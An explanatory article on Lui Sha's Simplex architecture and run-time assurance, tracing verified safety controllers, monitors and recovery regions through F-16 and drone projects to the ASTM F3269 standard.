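# Lui Sha's Simplex architecture in aircraft, autonomous vehicles and run-time assurance standards

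## What is the Simplex architecture, and how much of it did aviation already have?

The Simplex architecture is a design for computer-controlled machines that gives a machine two controllers. A complex, capable performance controller, which nobody has been able to verify fully, runs the machine in normal operation. A much simpler safety controller, which engineers have verified, remains in reserve. A monitor, also verified, switches control to the safety controller before the machine reaches a state from which it cannot recover.

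Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, works on real-time systems, which are computer systems that must produce correct results on time. Sha developed Simplex in the 1990s with colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

Simplex addresses the problem that useful control software tends to become too complex to check fully. Tests cover only a small fraction of the states a large program can enter, and mathematical proof becomes impractical well before the program has all the features its users want. Designers of a machine that must not fail therefore seem to have to give up those features or trust unproven code.

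Sha's group first developed Simplex so that engineers could safely upgrade feedback control and radar systems without shutting them down. Factories had a similar need. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a line manager who rejected a process improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Running copies of one program on several computers and having them vote did not solve the problem, because a majority can outvote a broken computer but every copy contains the same programming mistakes. Voting also creates what they call the upgrade paradox. A new version has no effect if it runs on a minority of the computers, however good it is, but once it runs on the majority, a bug in it brings the system down.

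Their solution was "analytic redundancy", in which two controllers can give different outputs as long as both meet the same requirements for the machine. An airliner's oxygen masks and pressurised cabin are redundant in this sense, since either will keep the passengers alive. An engineer can then install a new controller while the machine runs, with the old one as a backup. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the method on a chemical vapour deposition process, which lays down thin films of material.

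In avionics, "simplex" also describes a single channel with no redundancy, as opposed to duplex or triplex, so a simplex flight computer is close to the opposite of one built on the Simplex architecture. Tröger (2010), in *Software Dependability*, similarly uses "simplex unit" for software with no fault tolerance.

### One control cycle

A digital controller samples its sensors and issues a fresh command at short, regular intervals. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, sets out what happens in each interval:

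1. Sensors measure the machine, and modelling software turns the readings into an estimate of its state (position, speed, angle and so on).
2. Both controllers read the estimate, and each computes a command.
3. The monitor works out where the performance controller's command would take the machine by the next cycle, and whether the safety controller could still keep it safe from there.
4. If it could, the switch passes on the performance controller's command. Otherwise it passes on the safety controller's.
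5. The chosen command goes to the actuators, and also back to the model, which needs it for the next estimate.

The standard demonstration is an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only because a motorised cart keeps moving underneath it. Developers could upload an untested controller while the rod was balancing. If the new code began to let the rod topple, the old code took over.

The monitor only has to judge whether a command is safe, not whether it is correct. In the 2008 position paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the difference with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting routine that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A short check can establish whether the fast routine's output is in order. If it isn't, or if it comes too late, the slow routine does the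 sorting. Software engineers had used this scheme, called the recovery block, since the 1970s. Control has no equivalent check, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular rudder movement was right. It may still be possible to tell whether the aircraft would be recoverable afterwards. The monitor therefore rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows all others, including clumsy or wasteful ones.

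### The recovery region

Simplex depends on knowing which states the safety controller can recover from. The recovery region is a set of safe states that the machine never leaves once the safety controller takes over inside it. Sha and colleagues had already divided a plant's states into operational states, "mishap" states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The recovery region adds a guarantee that a particular controller will keep the machine safe if it takes over anywhere inside the region. A stronger safety controller has a larger region on the same machine.

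Engineers usually compute the region with a Lyapunov function, which behaves rather like a measure of stored energy. It gives each state x a number V(x) that is zero at the desired resting point and positive everywhere else, and that always falls as the machine moves under the safety controller. A machine that starts in the set of states where V(x) is at most some constant c therefore stays in that set, because leaving would require V to rise above c. The engineer makes c as large as possible without letting any unsafe state into the set.

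If a linear machine's state changes according to dx/dt = Ax + Bu and the safety controller sets the command u = Kx, then V(x) = xᵀPx works for any positive definite matrix P that makes (A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) negative definite. The region V(x) ≤ c is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. Each physical limit, such as the end of the pendulum's track, takes the form aᵀx ≤ 1, and the ellipse touches it when c = 1/(aᵀP⁻¹a). The smallest of these values of c gives the region that satisfies every limit. Motor limits take the same form because the command is a linear function of the state.

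An ellipse computed like this usually leaves out some states that the safety controller could handle. This is safe, but the monitor will sometimes take control away from a performance controller that was doing no harm. Machines that mix continuous motion with discrete changes of mode need other tools, and Yang, Islam and colleagues find the region for them using barrier certificates, which are related to Lyapunov functions. The design of the safety controller is also still an open research subject. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems with Simplex*, point out that existing methods set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course. Proving that the machine stays safe does not by itself establish how soon it will return to normal.

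Why the monitor has to act before the edge is easiest to see in a deliberately simple case of Crenshaw's. A dot moves along a line towards a wall at 50 metres. The performance controller drives it at the full 1 metre per second, and the safety controller brakes at 1/7 of a metre per second squared, which stops it in 3.5 metres. At full speed, then, the dot is recoverable up to 46.5 metres. (At speed v the limit is 50 − 3.5v², so a recovery region generally involves speed as well as position.)

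The monitor checks once a second. When the dot is at 45 metres, the monitor predicts that it will be at 46 by the next check. The dot could still brake from there and stop at 49.5, so the performance controller keeps control. When the dot is at 46, the monitor predicts 47, and braking from there would end at 50.5, past the wall. The monitor therefore switches at 46, while the dot is still half a metre inside the region, and the dot stops at 49.5. If the monitor waited until the dot had left the region, the dot could no longer stop before the wall. Phan (2019) similarly defines an action as unrecoverable if, within one time step, it would lead to a state from which the safety controller cannot guarantee safety.

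Crenshaw's dot has perfect sensors and moves exactly as commanded. Real machines have imperfect sensors and don't follow commands exactly, so they need a further margin. The pendulum's monitor used two envelopes, both from Lyapunov calculations. The outer one marked the limit within which the rod could still be kept from falling, and the performance controller kept control only inside the smaller, inner one.

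The guarantee also depends on conditions outside the mathematics of control. Sha lists three things to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the safety controller or the architecture around it, the verified parts always run on time, and the safety controller works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. The third condition covers only the faults they thought to include. Crenshaw notes that a bad sensor could have toppled the pendulum even with Simplex working as designed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how the machine responds, so a safety controller designed for the intact machine may not work on the damaged one.

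### One simple backup or several complex versions

In the 1990s, the established way to handle software faults was diversity. Separate teams wrote the same program from the same specification, the versions ran side by side, and the system used the majority output. In *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001), Sha asked whether this makes software more robust and proposed a simple backup instead.

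The argument starts from a model of reliability. Course slides based on Sha's own, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, build it on three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A formula that fits the first two is

R = exp(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability of running for a time t without failure, C is the complexity of the software, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. The third postulate means that three versions must share the budget that one version would have had.

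If k = C = t = 1 and E = 10, a single version that gets all the effort has a reliability of exp(−0.1), or 0.905. If three versions split the effort equally, each has a reliability R of exp(−0.3), or 0.741. The vote is correct when at least two of the three work, which has probability R³ + 3R²(1 − R), or 0.833. The three-version system is therefore less reliable than a single version built with the same total effort.

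That result does not hold for every budget. Tröger, summarising Sha's article, says the single version is always more reliable, but under the formula voting is more reliable above an effort of about 22, with the other values unchanged. The table shows the calculations for two budgets. It includes arrangements in which a perfect check replaces the vote, so the system survives if any one version works.

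| Arrangement, same total effort | E = 10 | E = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One complex version | 0.905 | 0.9900 |
| Three complex versions, majority vote | 0.833 | 0.9974 |
| Three complex versions, perfect check | 0.983 | 0.99997 |
| One complex version and one a tenth as complex, perfect check | 0.996 | 0.99996 |

Flight software has to be far more reliable than 0.905, so the right-hand column is more relevant to aircraft, and the results there are not, by themselves, an argument against diversity. The better objection is that the model assumes versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Tröger reports that after a million random tests per program, about half of the faults involved two or more versions. Different people had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem,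 and voting does not protect against faults that most of the versions share.

The table also shows how much the results depend on the perfect check. With the smaller budget, replacing the vote with such a check raises the reliability of three complex versions from 0.833 to 0.983, a bigger gain than anything the simple backup adds. But the formula assumes that the check takes no effort to build and never fails. It also assumes, plausibly but without measurements, that failure rates stay constant over time, that halving the effort doubles the failure rate, and that the backup fails independently of the main version.

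The formula leaves out probably the best reason for a simple backup, which is that engineers can prove properties of a simple controller. Without such a proof, there is no recovery region for the monitor to check against. A designer with three complex controllers could choose between them but would have no guarantee about any of them.

### What aviation already had

Aviation mostly relies on design-time assurance, in which a component's makers show by process, analysis and test that it is fit for its safety role before it flies. How much they must show depends on the component's design assurance level, which reflects how severe a failure would be. Level A, the strictest, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Run-time assurance keeps a system safe by monitoring it in operation and intervening when necessary. Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, which the later industry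 standard ASTM F3269 covers for unmanned aircraft. Simplex still requires design-time assurance, but it confines the strictest requirements to the monitor and the safety controller.

Aircraft makers were already mixing levels in this way. Sha gives the example of a flight guidance system that is too complex to meet anything stricter than Level C but steers a Level A autopilot. The overall flight control system has to meet Level A. According to Sha, engineers had worked out such designs case by case, and he wanted to turn them into a general pattern with proofs. In the example, as in Simplex, a less trusted component sends commands through a more trusted one, but Sha describes no second guidance system to switch to and no recovery region.

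Backups of a different design from the main system also predate Simplex. The AFTI/F-16, an American research fighter of the 1980s, had an analogue backup to protect against a software fault common to its three digital channels. This backup is a precedent for Simplex's reserve controller, but it isn't evidence that Sha's group took the idea from the aircraft.

Sha's favourite precedent is the Boeing 777. According to the 2008 paper, the airliner has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which are simple and well understood after more than 25 years of use. Sha writes that under the normal controller the aircraft "should fly within the stability envelope of its secondary controller", which would make it very nearly a Simplex system.

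*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), written from inside the company, supports only part of this. The 777 has three modes. In Normal, the primary flight computers provide every function, including protection against stalls and excessive bank. In Secondary, the same computers run a reduced set of functions without that protection. In Direct, the units that drive the control surfaces bypass the computers and follow the pilot's controls. The aircraft therefore has a simpler way to fly as a backup to the sophisticated one. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) lists dissimilarity and common-mode faults among the issues the design had to consider.

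The trigger for switching is different, however. In Bartley's account, the system drops to Secondary when equipment fails, for example when all air data is lost, and to Direct when all three flight computers fail or the pilot throws a switch. Bartley describes no check on whether the aircraft is still in a state the secondary laws could recover from. On this description, a normal control law that was flying the aircraft badly on healthy equipment would stay in control until the pilot intervened. Bartley also does not say the secondary laws came from the 747, and notes that the 747-400 had mechanical primary flight controls, so it is unclear what Boeing could have carried over.

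The 777 also gives the pilot, its least verifiable component, more authority than Simplex would. The control wheel gets heavier as the aircraft nears its bank limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed the limit. Boeing chose to discourage such commands but let the pilot decide, whereas a Simplex monitor would reject them. These aircraft offer no clear precedent for Simplex's state-based test for taking control away. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, derived that test from the physical system's path through its possible states and applied it in every sampling period.

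## How has Simplex been used in aircraft and drone flight control?

In 2000 Danbing Seto and two co-authors published a case study through the Software Engineering Institute on using Simplex to land an F-16 fighter automatically. They designed the safety controller, also called the "baseline controller", for a mathematical model of the aircraft. They used linear matrix inequalities, a technique that lets a computer search for a controller and its Lyapunov function together. The first F-16 landing entirely under computer control came eight years later, in a demonstration by Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force Test Pilot School (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2008).

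### Run-time assurance gets its name

The term "run-time assurance" came from industry. In the Air Force Research Laboratory report *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (2013), Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues credit the original concept to Lockheed Martin and Barron Associates, a Virginia engineering company, and date it to as early as 2002. They describe it as similar to Simplex and call their own architecture "inspired from the works of Barron Associates and CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University).

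Their switching rule makes the delay in switching explicit. Let X_B be the safety controller's recovery region and x the current state. The reaction time T is the delay between recognising the need for a switch and completing it, which includes computing and communication. X_A(x, T) is the set of all states the machine could reach from x within T under the performance controller. The performance controller may stay in charge only while

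X_A(x, T) ⊂ X_B

The whole set has to lie inside the recovery region, because the machine could be anywhere in that set when the safety controller takes over. Crenshaw's dot, for example, had to switch at 46 metres to stop before the wall. If the switch took a second to complete, the monitor would have to trigger it at 45 metres.

Clark and colleagues also have the monitor switch when it detects a fault in the performance controller, even if the aircraft is far from the edge of the region. Sha's monitor would leave a faulty controller in charge until the fault threatened the aircraft. Looking for faults directly could give an earlier warning, but it complicates the monitor, which engineers have to verify. The monitor also has to distinguish controller faults from failures elsewhere in the aircraft that can look like them.

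Finally, they add a steering controller, which can return the aircraft to the recovery region from some states just outside it and hold the aircraft there until the safety controller takes over. This gives the performance controller more room to fly in, but adds another component to verify.

### Several ways to recover

If the only safety controller has a small recovery region, the performance controller may have so little room to operate that it is hardly worth installing. The Air Force laboratory and Barron Associates began a project on this problem in 2013, which led to a 2015 report by John Schierman and colleagues.

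*Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a set of slides on the programme that Schierman led, says that the team "started with Simplex Framework" and names Sha, Bruce Krogh and Seto. The team then added multiple recovery actions. The slides describe this later programme, so they do not show whether the 2002 concept also drew on Simplex.

With several recovery options, the performance controller can operate wherever at least one of them would work. The framework also covers several levels of control, from mission planning and path planning to the inner loop that moves the control surfaces. Each level has a contract that states what the level guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. For instance, the inner loop might guarantee to follow any path whose turns are no tighter than the aircraft can fly. The monitor checks the contracts in flight, so it can catch a bad plan before the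 control surfaces move in response.

Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, applied run-time assurance to small private aircraft. American general aviation averaged more than 550 deaths a year between 2001 and 2010, and loss of control caused over 40 percent of the fatal accidents. Even a simple autopilot could prevent many of these accidents, but installing one in a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, sometimes more than the aircraft was worth. Hook and colleagues, who included staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, proposed pairing a cheap, uncertified autopilot with a certified monitor, which would watch the autopilot's inputs and outputs and disconnect it if it was steering the aircraft towards an unrecoverable state.

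The safety controller in this design is the pilot. That keeps the cost down, since pilots already have to qualify to fly the aircraft by hand, but nobody can compute a recovery region for a pilot. Relying on the pilot also conflicts with the reason for fitting the autopilot. Many of the accidents it should prevent happen when pilots become disoriented at night or in cloud, and a monitor that disconnects the autopilot in those conditions returns control to the same pilot. Hook and colleagues recognise this problem and want designers to ensure that the pilot can recover the aircraft at the moment of failure, or to provide another safeguard, such as a parachute for the whole aircraft.

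Other projects use different components as the performance controller. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) uses a component that has learned its behaviour from data, and cites Clark and colleagues' study. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, research for NASA and the FAA, works through a case study on paper, covering the flight and propulsion controls of a notional electric aircraft that takes off vertically.

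### A machine-checked proof

All these designs assume that a sound monitor and a sound safety controller make a safe system when combined. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center proved a general rule for when this is true. They used PVS, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The paper documents its descent from Simplex by citing Sha's 2001 article, the 1998 Simplex work, the Clark study and the Schierman report.

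The rule involves three statements that may be true or false of the system at any moment. S is the safety property, such as "the two drones are more than 20 metres apart". M is the monitor's test, and the performance controller may continue while M is true. G is a handover condition that the designer chooses, and it does the work of the recovery region. The monitor checks M at least once every τ seconds. S then remains true throughout if three conditions hold:

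1. At the start, S is true, and so is M or G (or both).
2. If the performance controller runs from a safe state under the monitor's checks, S stays true, and M or G is true whenever it stops.
3. If the safety controller starts when G is true, S stays true for as long as it runs.

The second condition matters most because it ensures that G is true when M becomes false. The third condition then guarantees that the safety controller can handle the state. The performance controller can therefore never bring the system to a state that the monitor rejects and the safety controller cannot handle.

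The performance controller appears only in the second condition, where the proof needs only a limit on what the controller can do between checks, such as a maximum speed. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its commands, so the controller can be a black box, even a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the limit holds. Hook and colleagues, however, thought the controller "need not be a total black box", and that a certification case would be stronger with some evidence that it works in at least part of the aircraft's range.

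One of NASA's examples is a drone that follows another along a line. Suppose the follower can close on the leader at up to 10 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and must stay at least 20 metres behind. The monitor checks the gap every half second. In the worst case, the leader flies at its minimum speed and the follower at its maximum.

Braking reduces the closing speed from 10 metres per second to zero in 5 seconds. The average closing speed over that time is 5 metres per second, so the gap shrinks by 25 metres. The gap can also shrink by 5 metres between one check and the next, before the monitor notices anything. The monitor must therefore switch once the gap is down to

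20 + 5 + 25 = 50 metres

If a check finds a gap just above 50 metres, the black box keeps control for another half second and can reduce the gap to just above 45. The next check triggers the switch, braking uses up 25 metres, and the follower ends just over 20 metres behind the leader. For a minimum gap D, a maximum closing speed c and a braking rate A, the switching distance is D + cτ + c²/(2A). Rarer checks need a larger gap: with a check every 2 seconds, the follower would have to switch at 65 metres. (The condition printed in the paper gives 44.75 metres for the original figures, and a smaller gap as checks become rarer, so it appears to contain a misprint.)

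Slagel and colleagues also proved a version in which the safety controller can hand control back, which also requires M to be true again at that moment. They used it for a fixed-wing aircraft that must stay inside a circular airspace. An unverified controller flies the aircraft in the inner part, and the safety controller turns the aircraft back if it enters the surrounding band. The band is wide enough if its width equals the farthest the aircraft can fly between checks plus twice its largest turning radius.

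The proof covers mathematical models of aircraft, and Slagel and colleagues do not address the difficulties of putting run-time assurance into an industrial product. An engineer can still use the proof to see exactly which assumptions have to be true of the real aircraft.

### When damage changes the aircraft

One of those facts is how the aircraft responds to its controls. The follower's 50 metres is enough only if it can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If damage halves that figure, braking takes 50 metres instead of 25, and a follower that starts to brake 45 metres behind the leader will hit it.

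RSimplex, which Wang and colleagues published in 2018 with Sha as a co-author, is a partial answer. It adds an unknown term to the linear model of the machine:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + f(x, t)

f is small for an intact machine, and damage makes it larger. An extra component, the uncertainty monitor, estimates f by comparing the machine's motion with the motion a model of the intact machine predicts for the same command. The command cancels out of this comparison, so a faulty performance controller cannot distort the estimate. The estimate is a smoothed version of f, so a sudden change takes a little time to show.

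RSimplex switches to the safety controller if the estimate passes a threshold or the machine is about to leave the recovery region. It also uses a different kind of safety controller, which keeps the machine within a known distance of an ideal model's behaviour as long as f stays within set bounds. Engineers can then compute the recovery region from the ideal model and shrink it by that distance, so that it remains valid after the damage.

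The bounds on f must be known in advance, so someone has to decide how bad the damage could be. Wang and colleagues also assume a minimum time between failures and no sensor or actuator failures. The last assumption rules out many aircraft failures, such as a jammed rudder. It also rules out the follower's weakened brakes. Their worked example is an inverted pendulum, in which damage to the cart's wheels would increase friction.

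### NASA's drone flights

Small drones are a cheap way to test run-time assurance in flight. *Ensuring Quadrotor Safety Through Geofencing with Run Time Assurance*, a thesis on keeping a four-rotor drone inside a boundary, uses "the Simplex method" as the standard name for switching between controllers. It compares switching with an optimisation-based filter, which adjusts an unsafe command instead of handing control to a second controller.

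NASA ran a much larger flight campaign at Langley. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (2024), Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe 115 flights, mostly with an eight-rotor drone that carried a commercial autopilot and a separate safety system. In the first 61 flights, from August 2021 to July 2022, the safety system only logged what it would have done. In the remaining 54, which ran until October 2023, it could change the autopilot's mode.

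The system checked for several hazards at once. If the drone came within 50 feet of a building, it ordered a hover. If the pilot's radio link failed, it sent the drone to an assigned landing point, and if less than 200 seconds of battery life remained, it ordered an immediate landing. When several hazards occurred together, the system chose the most urgent response. On one flight, the drone was between two buildings, which called for a hover, and above a dense crowd, which called for an immediate landing. The system correctly began to land. The autopilot responded almost immediately in nearly all cases.

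The buildings and crowds existed only in software, and the test team fixed the wind at a high value in the risk calculation so that flying over a crowd was enough to trigger a response. After each response, the pilot took over and flew the drone past the hazard. The flights therefore tested whether the system detected hazards and chose the planned response, but not whether that response would have kept the drone safe. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that the flights were not a full validation.

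The system also lacked a separate backup controller, an essential part of Simplex. Hovering, returning and landing were all modes of the commercial autopilot, the component that the safety system was meant to guard against. If the autopilot had lost the ability to control the drone, the safety system would have had nothing else to switch to. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need an independent, highly assured controller. They call their design run-time assurance and do not cite Simplex. Its triggers are mostly fixed thresholds, not derived from a computed recovery region.

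### Auto GCAS

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is in operational use. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, flying into terrain accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot was disoriented or had passed out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot over Arizona who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds.

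The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. The system takes control when it detects that a collision with the ground is imminent. *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes a simplified version of the recovery, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 G until its nose is above the horizon, then returns control to the pilot. The paper reports that Auto GCAS had saved six aircraft and seven lives by the start of 2018, but these figures don't include the crashes it failed to prevent or the times it intervened needlessly.

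Auto GCAS looks a lot like Simplex with a human pilot as the performance controller. It acts on where the aircraft is heading, unlike the Boeing 777's reversion to simpler control laws, and replaces the pilot's commands with a simple manoeuvre. But its purpose is to protect pilots from their own lapses, not from unverified software.

No documented link connects Simplex to the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. Heidlauf and colleagues name the system's developers as Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and do not mention Simplex. They cite Seto's F-16 landing study only as an accessible introduction to the aircraft's dynamics. Lockheed Martin and the Air Force laboratory also appear in the history of run-time assurance, so their engineers could well have known about Simplex, but that isn't evidence that they used it. Hobbs and colleagues use an F-16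 incident to introduce run-time assurance, which shows how researchers now classify such systems, not where the design came from.

Auto GCAS's service record also does not supply the kind of guarantee that Simplex is meant to provide, which depends on knowing the recovery region, the set of states from which recovery succeeds. Heidlauf and colleagues challenge other researchers to find the boundary of this region for their simplified recovery in a 16-variable model of the F-16. Clark and colleagues noted in 2013 that one of the tools available for such problems already struggled with four variables.

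## Does ASTM F3269 contain the Simplex idea?

ASTM F3269 has the basic structure of Simplex, but it allows designs without the computed recovery region central to Sha's method, and it derives only partly from his work. The unmanned aircraft committee of ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, issued the first edition, F3269-17, in 2017. The current edition, F3269-21, is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

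The standard is for designers who want to use a component they cannot certify in the usual way, such as a machine-learning program or a commercial part whose source code is unavailable. Other components, developed to the required design assurance level, must keep the aircraft safe if that component misbehaves.

### The components

| F3269-21 | Simplex | Main difference in F3269-21 |
|---|---|---|
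| Complex Function | Performance controller | Can be any unassured function, including hardware or a person |
| Recovery Function | Safety controller | There can be several |
| Safety Monitor | Monitor | Can watch the Complex Function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both |
| RTA Switch | Part of the monitor | Is a separate component |
| Input Manager | No separate component | Checks data before the monitor and Recovery Functions use it |

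The switch makes F3269 more like Simplex than like some other forms of run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues treat switching as a critical feature of Simplex, in contrast to filters that adjust an unsafe command gradually. F3269-21 requires exactly one function to supply the output at any moment, so a filter that modifies the performance controller's command does not easily fit the standard.

The standard covers more than flight control. It calls whatever the architecture protects the "Larger System", which can be the whole aircraft or one part of it. In January 2021, while ASTM was still voting on the second edition, members of the group revising the standard explained their choices in a conference paper, *ASTM F3269*. In it, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues suggest that the same architecture could protect an engine or a program that combines sensor readings.

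### Thresholds and bounds

F3269-21 uses two limits. The Predefined Bounds are the hard limits of safe operation, and crossing them counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system. The Safety Monitor Trigger Threshold lies inside them and is the point where a Recovery Function takes over.

In NASA's example of one drone following another, the follower must stay at least 20 metres behind the leader, which is a Predefined Bound. The monitor switches when the gap falls to 50 metres, which is the trigger threshold. Gaps above 50 metres form what the standard calls the Nominal Region, and gaps between 20 and 50 metres form its Recovery Region.

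F3269's Recovery Region differs from the recovery region in Simplex. A follower 30 metres behind the leader and closing at 10 metres per second is in F3269's Recovery Region. It needs 25 metres to brake, so it will breach the 20-metre bound, which means it has already left the Simplex recovery region. A follower 200 metres back is inside the Simplex region because it can still brake in time, but F3269 places it in the Nominal Region.

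The standard describes four scenarios, all of which begin with the Complex Function in control. For the two drones, they would look like this:

- **Scenario a:** The gap stays above 50 metres, and the Complex Function keeps control.
- **Scenario b:** The gap falls below 50 metres, and a Recovery Function brakes. The gap opens up again, and the Complex Function resumes control.
- **Scenario c:** Braking holds the gap at 30 metres but does not reopen it, or the Complex Function's commands are still unacceptable. The Recovery Function stays in control, and the drones remain safe.
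- **Scenario d:** The gap shrinks below 20 metres despite the braking, and the system has failed.

If the recovery region is computed correctly, scenario d can happen only when one of the designer's assumptions, such as the assumed strength of the brakes, is false. F3269-21 also requires the Recovery Function to stay within the Predefined Bounds, but does not prescribe how to prove that it will.

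Scenario b creates a risk of "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth near the threshold. The standard advises designers to prevent this but leaves the method to them. For instance, they could switch at 50 metres but return control only at 60.

The threshold must also account for every delay. The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, adds up the time needed to process the sensor data, decide, begin the recovery and complete it. If the first three steps took the follower an extra 0.3 seconds in total, it could close by another 3 metres, and the threshold would have to move from 50 to 53 metres. An earlier threshold produces more false alarms, so F3269-21 calls for designers to specify an acceptable rate of them.

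### The coverage rule

The designer must also work out where the architecture can protect the aircraft at all. For each Recovery Function, the designer finds the set of operating points at which design-time evidence shows that it can keep the system safe. For each monitor, the designer finds the set of points at which it can reliably detect misbehaviour. The coverage of the whole system is

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

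where D_RF1 is the set for the first Recovery Function, D_M1 the set for the first monitor, and so on. A point is covered if at least one Recovery Function and at least one monitor work there.

Suppose an aircraft has one Recovery Function that works from 0 to 60 knots, another that works from 100 to 140, and a monitor that works from 20 to 120. The system then covers only 20 to 60 knots and 100 to 120 knots. From 0 to 20 and from 120 to 140, a Recovery Function would work, but the monitor could not reliably detect the need for it. Between 60 and 100, the monitor could detect a problem, but no Recovery Function could deal with it.

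F3269-21 forbids use of the system outside its coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers can deal with a gap by developing another monitor or Recovery Function, or by ruling out operation there. In this example, an aircraft accelerating from 60 knots must pass through the middle range to reach 100, so ruling out that range would also keep it from using the upper one.

The combined set for the Recovery Functions is the standard's nearest equivalent to the Simplex recovery region, but the formula applies to each point separately and does not require the aircraft to stay inside the set once a recovery begins. If the recovery at 105 knots worked by slowing the aircraft, it would soon be at 90 knots, where neither Recovery Function has been shown to work. The designer would have to rule out such a case when assessing the Recovery Function.

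### What the standard changes

The basic form of Simplex has one safety controller, but F3269-21 allows several Recovery Functions, as Schierman's framework did, and requires a priority scheme for choosing between them. If several monitors disagree, an arbitrator must make one choice. A recovery also need not save the aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone, ALAADy, designed to fly over unpopulated areas. If it crosses its geofence, the system ends the flight so that the drone cannot reach people.

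In F3269-21, a human can be either the Complex Function or a Recovery Function. In the standard's ground collision example, the pilot is the unassured part. ASTM notes that a pilot's licence is a kind of pedigree but does not fully address the ways people fail. Nagarajan and colleagues describe two other examples in which the pilot is a backup. In one, a machine-learning autopilot has an automatic Recovery Function, and the pilot can take over if that is not enough. In the other, an experimental aircraft has a neural network in its flight controls, and a human safety pilot is the catch-all recovery.

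These examples are hard to reconcile with the standard's definition of a Recovery Function as "assured", meaning supported by sufficient evidence. If a pilot's licence is not enough evidence for normal flying, it is unclear why it should be enough for rescuing a misbehaving aircraft. This objection applies less to the machine-learning autopilot, because the pilot is only its second line of defence.

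The Input Manager in F3269-21 addresses a weakness of early Simplex. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protected the machine only from faults in the complex controller. A false sensor reading could still cause errors in the monitor and the safety controller at once. The Input Manager first rejects or marks impossible values, such as a compass heading of 4,000 degrees. It then checks whether independently measured quantities agree with a model of how they should behave. The standard also requires designers to detect and handle failures in the run-time assurance components themselves.

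F3269 differs most from Simplex in how designers find the safe boundary. F3269-21 requires bounds, a threshold and evidence of coverage, but it prescribes no method for computing them, such as Lyapunov functions. Nagarajan and colleagues refer readers to Clark's 2013 study for the mathematics. A carefully designed Simplex controller could therefore serve as the core of an F3269 system, but compliance with F3269 does not by itself provide the kind of proof that Simplex was based on.

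The 2021 edition also moved away from Sha's emphasis on simplicity. The 2017 edition advised that the complexity of the recovery commands "should be minimized insofar as practicable", which was the clearest parallel to Sha's principle of using simplicity to control complexity. The main text of the 2021 edition omits this advice. Designers still have a practical reason to keep a Recovery Function simple, since they have to assure it, but a highly complex autopilot that had passed full certification could also qualify.

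The meaning of "complex" also changed. The 2017 edition defined a Complex Function as software whose effect on the aircraft was difficult to predict. The 2021 edition, F3269-21, redefined it as any function, in software or hardware, that was not developed under accepted aviation assurance practices. A simple commercial part with no development records now qualifies, whereas Sha's performance controller was unverified because it was too complex to verify.

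Simplex was originally meant to make software upgrades safe, and ASTM lists a very similar benefit for the 2021 edition: the Complex Function can be upgraded after certification with as little recertification as possible. This similarity does not show that ASTM took the goal from Simplex.

### Two accounts of its origin

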